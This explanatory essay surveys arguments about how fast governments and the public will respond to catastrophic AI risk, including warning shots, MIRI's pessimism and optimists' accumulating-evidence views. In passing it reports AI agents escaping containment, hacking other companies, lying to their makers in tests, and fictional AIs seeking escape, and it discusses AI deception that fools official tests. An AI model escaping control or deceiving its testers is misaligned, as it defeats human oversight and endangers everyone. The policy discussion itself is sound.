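# How quickly governments and the public are expected to respond to AI risk, and how such forecasts are argued

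## What counts as a response, and why its timing matters

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For more than a decade, a loose community of researchers, philosophers and donors has warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. They have disagreed about how governments and the public would respond. Some expected them to ignore the danger until it was too late. Others expected AI to be regulated roughly as other frightening technologies have been, with stricter rules as the danger became clearer. Both camps have made forecasts, a few of them precise enough to check.

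The forecasts are about the *societal response*, which is whatever governments, the public, researchers, companies and funders do because they think AI may cause extreme harm. This includes a law that makes AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, if fear of extreme harm is at least part of the reason for it, but not a copyright suit against an AI company.

### Extreme risk, and why people want to act early

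Extreme risk means harm on the scale of a global catastrophe. The most discussed case is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control, though that was before AI agents broke out of company tests that summer. Extreme risk also covers misuse, such as starting a pandemic with AI's help, and the seizure of power by a small group with privileged access to the best systems.

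With most technologies people learn from the first accidents. Those who worry about AI doubt that this will work here, partly because software is so easy to copy. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. A government that wants to prevent the training can watch a small number of very large data centres. Once the model exists, it has to watch almost every small cluster that could run a copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all the copies are gone. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on more capable general AI.)

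*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that timing also matters because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a government that starts only when the dangerous ability arrives will finish too late. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The paper also lists reasons why society might get more time than this suggests. AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, and new technologies would still need slow experiments and supply chains.

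### Who responds, and how far

The forecast that "society will wake up" to AI risk is hard to assess because the public, politicians and officials, AI researchers, companies and funders can each start taking the risk seriously without the others. Which group matters depends on the response in question. An agreement between laboratories to hold back a model mainly needs the support of the heads of those laboratories, while a national law needs the support of legislators. Alignment research, work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, needs money and researchers and could grow a great deal without the public noticing.

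A group's alarm also doesn't determine what it will do. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which urges governments to prepare for the automation of AI research. The paper warns that this automation could go out of control and notes that the leading companies are aiming for it.

So it helps to split the response into stages as well as actors.

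| Stage | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Attention | News coverage and everyday talk about the danger |
| Stated concern | People saying they are worried, in polls, speeches or open letters |
| Inquiry | Hearings, official reports, investigations of an incident |
| Money | Grants for safety research, budgets for a regulator's staff |
| Law | Binding duties on those who build or use AI |
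| Enforcement | Inspections, fines, a release that a regulator stops |

Responses often follow this order, but there are many exceptions. Donors may pay for research years before newspapers take an interest, and a legislature can pass a law that few voters have heard of. The *response lag* is the time between a warning and a given step of response. It means little unless the step is named, because the same warning could lead to a first hearing after three months and a first fine after ten years.

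A forecast made some years ago that the major AI companies would have written plans for managing extreme risks by the end of 2025 would have been correct. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. But it would have been wrong to predict that most of these practices would be legal duties by then, since most remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

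A similar gap exists between law and enforcement. The European Union has a general law on AI, the AI Act, and an AI Office to help apply it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts about the future of European AI policy. The panel thought it desirable for the Office to become a powerful enforcement agency but reached no strong consensus on whether it would. They also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development of larger and more capable models for safety reasons. A panellist could doubt that either would happen and still agree that Europe had already responded.

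### Three ways to state the timing

The simplest way to forecast when a response will come is to give a calendar date. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) gives a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Such a rule might require developers to test a model in a simulation, or to have a separate "lie detector" model assess its answers. Anyone can check this forecast when the date arrives, though people may disagree about what counts as "sensible". But the forecast could come true even if the rules came too late, for example if a law passed in 2034 and the systems it was meant for had done their damage in 2031.

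One can instead tie the response to a *level of AI capability*. In a comment on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett explained that his claim was of this kind. He did not think the policies of 2023 were sufficient. His claim was about how well society would respond at each point, given the evidence and AI's abilities at the time, and he expected stricter rules as AI became a larger part of life. On this view, weak rules for weak systems are not a sign of failure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to policy design. It recommends that security and safety policies follow demonstrations of capability, while policies on jobs and training can wait for measurable effects such as lost work or falling wages, which may come years later.

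People often disagree about whether AI has reached a given capability level. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but once they climb into the mist, they cannot agree on whether they are inside the cloud. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord uses a stricter definition but agrees that the point is debatable. If someone forecast in 2020 that governments would act "when AGI arrives", people could now disagree about whether that time has come.

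The remaining way is to ask whether the response comes before it is too late. This matters most to the people who are worried, and is the hardest to score. Peter Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day decide they want to. He describes 15 developments that could take the option away, including the spread of untracked chips and the release of a dangerous model that anyone can download. He grades four of these as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

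Progress in training methods is one of the five. Estimates of how fast it cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years at the slowest rate, but about three in two years at the fastest. A rule that relies on finding large data centres would then miss such training. Because the estimates vary so widely, nobody can say in which year such a rule would stop working. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Peter Barnett concludes that people may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

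### Why a forecast of response needs a forecast of AI

A little notation makes the dependence plain. Let $W$ be the date of a warning that decision-makers heed, $L$ the response lag from that warning to the step that would help, and $N$ the date after which the step no longer helps. The response comes in time if

$$W + L < N.$$

Political knowledge mostly helps to forecast $L$. The other two dates depend heavily on how AI develops, and opinions about that differ enormously. Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster who expects rapid progress, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose, crudely, that either milestone marks $N$, and that a warning in 2027 leads to an effective law in 2030. The law would have about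 an even chance of being in time on Kokotajlo's dates and a much better chance on Ord's, even if the two agreed completely about the politics.

These dates also change quickly. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median date for AI good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. A government could push the dates back by deliberately slowing AI development, which would itself be a societal response. A forecast of AI progress therefore includes an assumption about politics, and anyone who uses it to forecast politics should know what that assumption is.

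The notice society gets, the gap between $W$ and $N$, depends most on how fast *takeoff* is, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems cause visible trouble for years first, so legislatures have time to react and correct their mistakes. A fast takeoff might last months or less. Much of the technical argument concerns what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, $r$. Once AI does all the research on AI, each improvement enlarges the research workforce, but further improvements become harder to find.

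- If $r < 1$, the growing difficulty dominates and progress fades.
- If $r = 1$, the two forces cancel and progress continues at the same rate.
- If $r > 1$, progress accelerates for as long as that remains true.

Central estimates of $r$ from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks, less time than most parliaments need to pass a bill. However, the estimates rest on limited data, and other constraints may well slow progress. If experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, the available figures suggest that better software alone could not produce this acceleration.

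Slow progress changes the politics as well as the time available. Ord notes that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, two presidential terms will have passed in the United States, possibly with double-digit unemployment from AI and much stronger public feeling about AI. He adds that by then people may have stopped listening to those who warned of catastrophe, because so many years had passed without one.

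### Warning shots, risk awareness moments and the default

A *warning shot* is an event that makes a future AI catastrophe seem real to decision-makers without being one itself. The EA Forum's topic page *Warning shot* uses the term more narrowly, for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises such concern and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, but notes that writers often mix up the three terms. Under the wider definition, the event may be fairly small but must change minds. This makes warning shots awkward to forecast, since two people may agree that an AI system broke into a company's computers but disagree about whether that was a warning or a bug.

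Much hope still rests on warning shots. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that measures that look politically infeasible, such as pauses or mandatory oversight, may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, sets out what such an incident would need in order to produce effective action. It has to be likely to happen, and to happen early enough. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and someone must have a policy ready.

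A pandemic engineered with AI's help would easily be visceral enough to alarm people, but investigators might never establish that AI had played a part, and the disaster could become a reason to build more AI for medicine. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, written by advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, points out that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths and that society has since done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. It also raises the possibility that a warning shot strong enough to persuade people would come only after the point of no return.

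The researcher Oliver Guest proposed the term *risk awareness moment* for the point after which concern among the relevant people is high enough that extreme measures become possible, though not certain. An accident might cause it, but so might a persuasive book or a gradual change of opinion. The moment is specific to a group, so laboratory heads might reach theirs years before legislators do, and in a fast takeoff the general public might never reach one. Even a fully convinced government might fail to act, for instance because it could not trust a rival state to hold back too.

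The *default response* is what society would do about AI risk without special effort by people already worried about it. Nobody can observe it directly, because worried people have been briefing officials and funding policy groups all along. When a government acts, it is hard to say how much it would have done without them, so people can cite the same law as evidence that society responds by itself or that lobbying works.

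### What hangs on the answer

The forecast matters chiefly because it affects where people worried about AI should put their effort. If strong regulation is coming anyway, campaigning for it adds little. Matthew Barnett drew this conclusion in 2023 and urged effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) to work less on making regulation happen and more on making it well aimed. His example of badly aimed regulation was the American copyright law of 1998, which banned breaking digital locks even where the copying itself was lawful. He also wanted more work on problems that society would probably miss, such as the slow drift of future AI systems' values over the long term. If he is wrong that strong regulation is coming anyway, following his advice would do harm, because the people best placed to raise the alarm would have spent their time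 on the details of rules that were never made.

The expected response also affects which technical research is worth doing. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks safety plans by how much political will they require. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years of safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. If only the US government takes the matter seriously, there might be one to three years. A leading company acting alone might have only its lead over competitors, which is two to nine months. In a still worse case, a small team inside the company does what it can with a little computing power. A research programme that needs five years makes sense only in the first case.

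Ord argues against planning around a single date because the uncertainty is so wide. Founding a research field or training students helps only if there is time, and he thinks some people should do such work while others prepare for AI that comes soon. He opposes waiting until the uncertainty is resolved, since only the bluntest responses would remain by then. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm.

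To get around this problem, Peter Barnett proposes that governments take steps now that cost relatively little and keep the larger decision open, such as tracking where AI chips are and how capable the newest models have become. But these steps are also a response, and governments would have to take them before they were convinced that they needed to.

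## Arguments that the response will come too late

Governments rarely act on a danger before they believe in it, and some writers predict that the warning that convinces them about AI will come too late ($W > N$ in the notation above). Others predict that governments would respond badly even if they were convinced early, with a lag $L$ that is too long however early the warning comes. Both claims owe much to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have been making them for well over a decade.

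### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the first claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He was answering people who thought AGI was so distant that work on its safety could wait. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled out questionnaires in a room while smoke drifted in. Five of the eight groups neither left nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person hides their own worry while checking the others for signs of alarm, and sees people who look calm because they are doing the same.

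A fire alarm breaks this deadlock, Yudkowsky thinks, though not by giving better evidence. Most alarms are false, so a ringing bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But the bell creates *common knowledge*: everybody hears it, and everybody knows that the others hear it too. Nobody looks foolish for walking out. His argument then runs:

1. People hold back from acting on an uncertain danger largely because they fear looking foolish, though they tell themselves that the evidence is too thin.
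2. Only a sign that everyone accepts, and knows the others accept, removes this fear.
3. No such sign that AGI is near will appear before AGI itself.
4. So people who wait for the sign will wait until it is too late to help much.

Most of the essay defends the third premise. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough cannot see it coming, others are unlikely to. Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and frontier work always feels hard. People can also explain away any milestone. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess took less general intelligence than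 they had supposed.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. He concluded that their confidence about the coming decades did not come from any model of progress. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers that asked nearly the same question in two ways. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every *task* within 44 years, but at every *occupation* only after 121 years.

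Katja Grace, who had led that survey, doubts that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people, making an unbearable noise, or giving nervous people something to point to besides their own fear. More importantly, she argues that people often come to worry about a danger without any alarm. Concern about the ozone layer, for instance, began with a few people and spread as evidence accumulated. She thinks the fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

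Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. She suggests writing cautious rules years before an emergency, when doing so does not make anyone look frightened. For example, a law could require a company to stop training a model if the model produces a specified test result. The law would then create common knowledge, even if the test result alone was open to dispute.

Her objection seems right. The smoke experiments lasted minutes and involved students whose only task was to fill in a form, whereas governments argue for years and employ people to look for risks. The third premise also concerns only signs that AGI is *near*, and a legislature can restrict a technology because of harm it has already seen, without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. But a bias towards looking relaxed remains, and it makes the response slower than the evidence warrants. Grace admits that the ordinary process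 of accumulating concern "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". Whether a slow response is also a late one depends on how fast AI develops, which the essay does not forecast and Yudkowsky insists nobody can.

His one forecast about society was that any general panic about AI would start by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and would focus on relatively trivial dangers.

### Will elites manage "just fine"?

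Four years earlier Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had asked a broader question in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). He wanted to know whether the people who make the big decisions in government and business would, by default, handle AI well. He had four reasons for doubt: otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety; many of those who had once expected AI soon had not taken its safety seriously; elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War; and AI might arrive suddenly.

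He then set out the case for hope more carefully than most optimists had. Its structure came from the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details:

1. AI will probably give visible signals before it arrives. Performance in fields such as vision and speech has mostly improved smoothly, and new ideas often need years of tweaking.
2. If elites see such signals, they will probably take safety measures. They acted on the risk from asteroids and spend heavily on climate change, and self-interest favours action on AI more than it does on climate.
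3. If they take safety measures, things will go well. Leaders can find the best experts by crude means such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems could help to make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser doubted each step. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10%, thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short. The argument needs every step to hold, so the probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, the first step had a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.7, the chance of all of them holding would be about 0.44, although each is likely. The overall chance of success would be at least that high, because things could also go well in other ways, for instance if AI turned out to be easy to control.

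His own answer was "probably not". In *Elites and AI* (2013) he collected other people's opinions, warning that they were simply the quotations he and two interns had found. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined elites trying to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late to matter. The philosopher Ken Taylor said nuclear technology had arrived during a war, when people were unlikely to use it well. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, was more hopeful. She said nobody would profit if AI got out of control and killed everyone, whereas somebody would have gained if Germany had built the atomic bomb first. Jonah Sinick, who had worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two.

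Paul Christiano gave the most developed optimistic view. He expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned once it became fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI with broadly human abilities was coming. He also expected each problem of controlling AI to be slightly harder and slightly more consequential than the one before, so that people could learn as they went. Companies would have reason to solve these problems, since a machine that does not do what its owner wants is worth less. Matthew Barnett later took a similar view, forecasting that rules would steadily tighten.

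A list of elite failures cannot settle this, because anyone can answer it with a list of successes. MIRI soon asked Sinick to study past cases more systematically, and MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarised his findings. Christiano's objection is better because it gives a reason AI might go differently, but it depends on early failures resembling later ones. If an AI system behaves well until it is able to resist correction, people get no practice at the large problem by dealing with the small ones. Muehlhauser's doubt about the third step therefore still stands, even if there are many visible signals.

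### After the warning shot

By 2022 some people worried about AI were hoping for a warning shot. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, argued against this hope in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. His proposed test was a ban on *gain-of-function research*, experiments that make a virus more dangerous or more contagious to study it.

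Soares thought restricting gain-of-function research should be far easier than restraining AI. A pandemic had just killed, by his count, tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The research depended largely on public money, and its supporters were a few scientists who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments had failed to restrict the research even after a disaster, they would not restrain AI after a warning, so warning shots would probably not change much.

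This argument rests on what Yudkowsky called, in a 2017 essay, the law of continued failure. He argued that a country careless enough to use a nine-digit number as the password to everyone's bank account will not change after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to learn from the theft would not have set up such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the opposite case in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable causes and went on to land six of the seven crews it sent to the Moon's surface. They argue that NASA could learn from the fire because it was already close to getting things right, and they do not think AI companies are close.

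Most readers favoured a reply by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in the comments on Soares's post. He wrote that one failure proves little, because a government can be good at one thing and bad at another that is objectively easier. He gave governments perhaps a 10% chance of behaving sanely on AI. Others in the thread thought that governments had largely limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and that this had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Kaj Sotala answered with a rule he recalled from the researcher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons, for example, were of little use in modern war, and manufacturers had good substitutes for ozone-damaging gases. AI is far from meeting Sandberg's condition, because many people want it.

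Several alignment researchers objected that Soares was focused on the wrong actor. Evan Hubinger's main hope was that a warning shot would change the behaviour of laboratories already sensitive to the risk, and Rohin Shah expected it to bring more alignment research. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot was unlikely but gave an 80% chance that researchers would move resources to safety and become more careful if one came, and another commenter offered to bet against him.

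It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried. When Soares's post appeared on the EA Forum, a reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain said that, on the contrary, it had been easy to influence, and asked which failed campaigns Soares had in mind. Another commenter said that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of an American spending bill because too few ordinary voters had pressed for it. One asked whether Soares would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. Governments did not, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding the research. They add that there was still little or no global coordination.

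Soares's evidence is a single case, which was partly reversed after about five years. That is too little to show that warning shots fail, but it supports the narrower conclusion that a disaster will not by itself produce the particular measure experts want. Part of the reason is that people disagree about what happened. Officials who believed that COVID-19 came from animals had no reason to see it as a warning about laboratories. After an AI disaster, many people may blame a bad chief executive, as one commenter predicted.

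### Who gains from going ahead

Other arguments concern incentives rather than beliefs, and would hold even if everyone saw the danger clearly. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, imagined the United States and China each choosing whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Building quickly makes a catastrophe more likely, but the winner gains control of everything. The two countries may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hurries whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

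How well the story holds depends on the numbers, as a simple model shows. Suppose that two countries moving at the same pace each have an even chance of winning, while one that hurries alone wins with probability $p$. Each country that hurries adds $d$ to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys both. Winning counts as 1, losing as 0 and catastrophe as $-C$. Hurrying is then the better choice for each country, whatever its rival does, if

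$$d < \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{p + C}.$$

If $p = 0.8$ and a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good ($C = 1$), a country will hurry as long as it thinks hurrying adds less than about 17 percentage points of risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad, the limit falls to about 3 points. Above the limit there is no dilemma, because a country would go slowly out of self-interest, whether or not it trusted its rival. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme, and they matter most at this point in the argument. Rivalry makes a late response likely if leaders think the danger is small. Persuading them that it is large could change their choice, but a single rival with a lower estimate would still race.

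Miller argues that investors in AI companies may ignore the chance that AI destroys everyone, because no other investment would be worth anything in that case either. He compares such an investor to a gambler who considers backing a horse with poor odds, then reads in the small print that the world will end if the horse loses. The gambler now bets everything, because the bet will either pay off or not matter. This reasoning works only for someone whose own money barely affects the outcome. It is a reason to expect little from investors, but it doesn't apply to a government that can stop the AI race.

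Near-term benefits make restraint harder still. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky contrasts AI with nuclear bombs, which did not produce gold. He likens AI to a bomb that produces more gold the higher it is turned up, until at some unpredictable setting it ignites the atmosphere. Because of these benefits, a disaster can also become an argument for more AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives two examples besides the engineered pandemic mentioned earlier. After hackers used Anthropic's AI to run a largely automated campaign in 2025, the company argued that the same abilities were crucial for defence. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30 percent, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers will probably want more of them.

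The gains from AI also go to a few companies that can afford to lobby, while the risk is spread across everyone. Noah C. Wilson, writing on the EA Forum, concludes that companies will not slow down voluntarily and that only a mass movement could force governments to make them slow down. Organised industries do sometimes lose. A commenter on the Forum's copy of Soares's post points to the law that let Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The law owed much to a campaign that lasted eight years and cost $100 million. The same commenter says campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform. That may be longer than the time available for AI, so this argument, like Grace's slow build-up of concern, depends on the speed of takeoff.

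Harm from AI may also stay abstract until it is overwhelming. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect that any disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak system, and that companies will blame it on a terrorist or on the system's stupidity. Small incidents may also get people used to AI misbehavior. They recall that in 2010 some people argued the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. By 2025, AI systems had done both in tests, and there was little reaction.

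*Warning shots* (2026), a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, challenges the comparison between AI and other slow-moving dangers. It argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because it was unlikely to kill them. Runaway AI would kill them, so once they understand this they should treat it like the threat of war. The post's best example is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had set one off. But a commenter on Soares's post had already drawn the opposite lesson from that history, because governments in the West hurried to build a bomb once physicists convinced them it was possible.

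### What MIRI now concedes

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* (2025) that "an increasing number already have". They quote American politicians of both parties, one of whom calls superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". They think the main obstacle is getting people to understand the danger. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* (2025) they add that speaking openly about extinction seems to be working, but that the officials who agree with them cannot solve the problem without many more in the United States and abroad. In June 2026 MIRI published a memo by Joe Rogero on promising signals about AI governance from China, alongside *Announcing: AI StopWatch*.

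This is in some tension with the law of continued failure. If officials mainly lack understanding, then explaining the risk to them can work, and a government that performs badly today might do much better soon. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote their book to change the outcome, could answer that they were describing only what happens by default, not what happens when people make an effort to warn officials.

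They have also become less skeptical that warning shots could help. In *Will there be warning shots?* they allow that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, and they cite the overthrow of Iraq's government as a precedent. Iraq had little to do with the attacks of September 11, 2001, but some US officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. A disaster could serve AI policy in the same way if people in government were ready with a plan. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point about individuals. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning only after years of thinking about what such a system would mean.

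Yudkowsky and Soares have not conceded that the response is adequate. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), they report that policymakers in Washington often believe the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix the problem. Google's chief executive had called the risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk grew. An adviser told Yudkowsky and Soares in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, still treats human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt development.

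A year later there were many candidate warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and hacked another company. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption of a sudden jump from "seems fine" to disaster looks weaker now that AI abilities have developed so unevenly. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* follows MIRI's line and urges people not to wait for such events. Even so, it allows at the end that effective rules might come through many smaller steps, including imperfect laws that governments improve over time, though it leaves open whether there is enough time for that.

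## Arguments that society will respond as AI grows stronger

Optimists about the response expect AI to become visibly more powerful over many years, and companies and governments to tighten their precautions as it does. They mostly accept that people are slow to act on dangers they have not seen. But they think warnings will come early enough for $W + L$, in the notation used earlier, to fall before $N$, even if nobody makes a special effort to draw attention to the risk.

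### An inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett argued in a November 2023 essay that society will respond as AI grows stronger. He thought people writing about AI risk kept relying on a rarely stated premise, which he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Under this assumption, governments pass serious safety rules only if a few already worried researchers do something dramatic.

One of his examples was *The next decades might be wild*, a speculative story that the researcher Marius Hobbhahn published in December 2022. In the story's 2030s, hackers steal and publish a drug-design model, which somebody uses to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. A personal assistant with internet access apparently tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre. A medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, and people have to destroy the facility to switch it off. Each incident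 soon drops out of the news, as an oil spill would. The researcher Stefan Schubert commented that this was implausible because people understand oil spills and don't take one as a sign of many more, whereas these harms would come from a poorly understood technology that was getting stronger every year. Barnett thought the political events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point, especially since AI had so far done little harm and barely affected the economy.

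In Hobbhahn's story, the public does demand AI regulation, much as people wanted banks regulated after 2008. Governments respond with laws that improve their poll ratings but achieve almost nothing else, partly because they fear losing the money AI brings in. AI safety also gets caught up in the culture wars, and a bill to check models for basic failures grows to cover inequality, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. The response fails even though people pay attention at least some of the time. To answer this story, Barnett needed evidence that governments would make rules that work, and a White House order that was only days old could not provide it.

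Barnett traced the assumption to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that rewrites itself and pulls far ahead of everyone. Governments would not regulate such a project because they would hardly know it existed. By 2023, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely and expected companies to release stronger and stronger systems on a large scale, where regulators could see them.

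He gave three reasons to expect sensible rules, even on a problem as technical as AI systems that deceive their testers:

- People think ahead, and they often rely on well-informed experts.
- AI's abilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate failures and study them.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing to care about.

Disagreement among experts weakens the first reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are optimists, argue that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus on AI risk because the main camps differ even in how they weigh evidence. A government that would rather not act can therefore find a qualified person who agrees with it. The third reason has a similar gap, because people who want to survive still have to decide which warnings to believe.

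Barnett would answer both problems by saying that evidence will resolve them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told him not to expect any official tests that a deceptive AI could not fool. Barnett disagreed, forecasting a 60 to 90% chance of sensible rules on deception. He did not claim that such rules would catch everything, but if deception turned out to be extremely hard to detect, he expected experiments to reveal this and regulators to adjust. His argument therefore depends mostly on his second reason, which requires the evidence to arrive in time and be clear enough to change minds.

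### Evidence that accumulates

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, had made a similar argument in 2019, though about AI researchers more than governments. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to fail in small ways before it failed in fatal ones, and developers to fix the underlying fault instead of patching over it. He thought they had a strong motive to do so because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

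Shah gave the example of unfair algorithms. Somebody noticed the problem, and a great deal of research on fairness followed. Companies kept using the systems meanwhile, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

In an online discussion of Shah's views, one reader doubted that the field worked this way. He said machine-learning researchers tend to try random fixes until something appears to work. For instance, makers of image generators had put up with models that left out whole classes of image because the pictures looked so good. Shah replied that people accept crude fixes when little is at stake. He thought people take a problem more seriously when it would be worse and when the evidence for it is more compelling. In his view, the problems people could clearly see in 2019 were not that bad, and it was not obvious that the very bad ones were real. If they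 were, he expected evidence to build up and people to act. He asked whether anyone would ignore compelling evidence that every AI system above a certain size would kill everybody.

Another reader answered that one unconvinced developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that people who ignore the evidence now may go on ignoring it. Shah agreed that this would be a serious problem if AI leapt ahead suddenly, but his argument was about a world without such a leap. His concession seems right, but the worry remains in a slow takeoff because competition can push a half-convinced developer to go ahead. Shah became less optimistic about competition after talking to specialists in AI governance.

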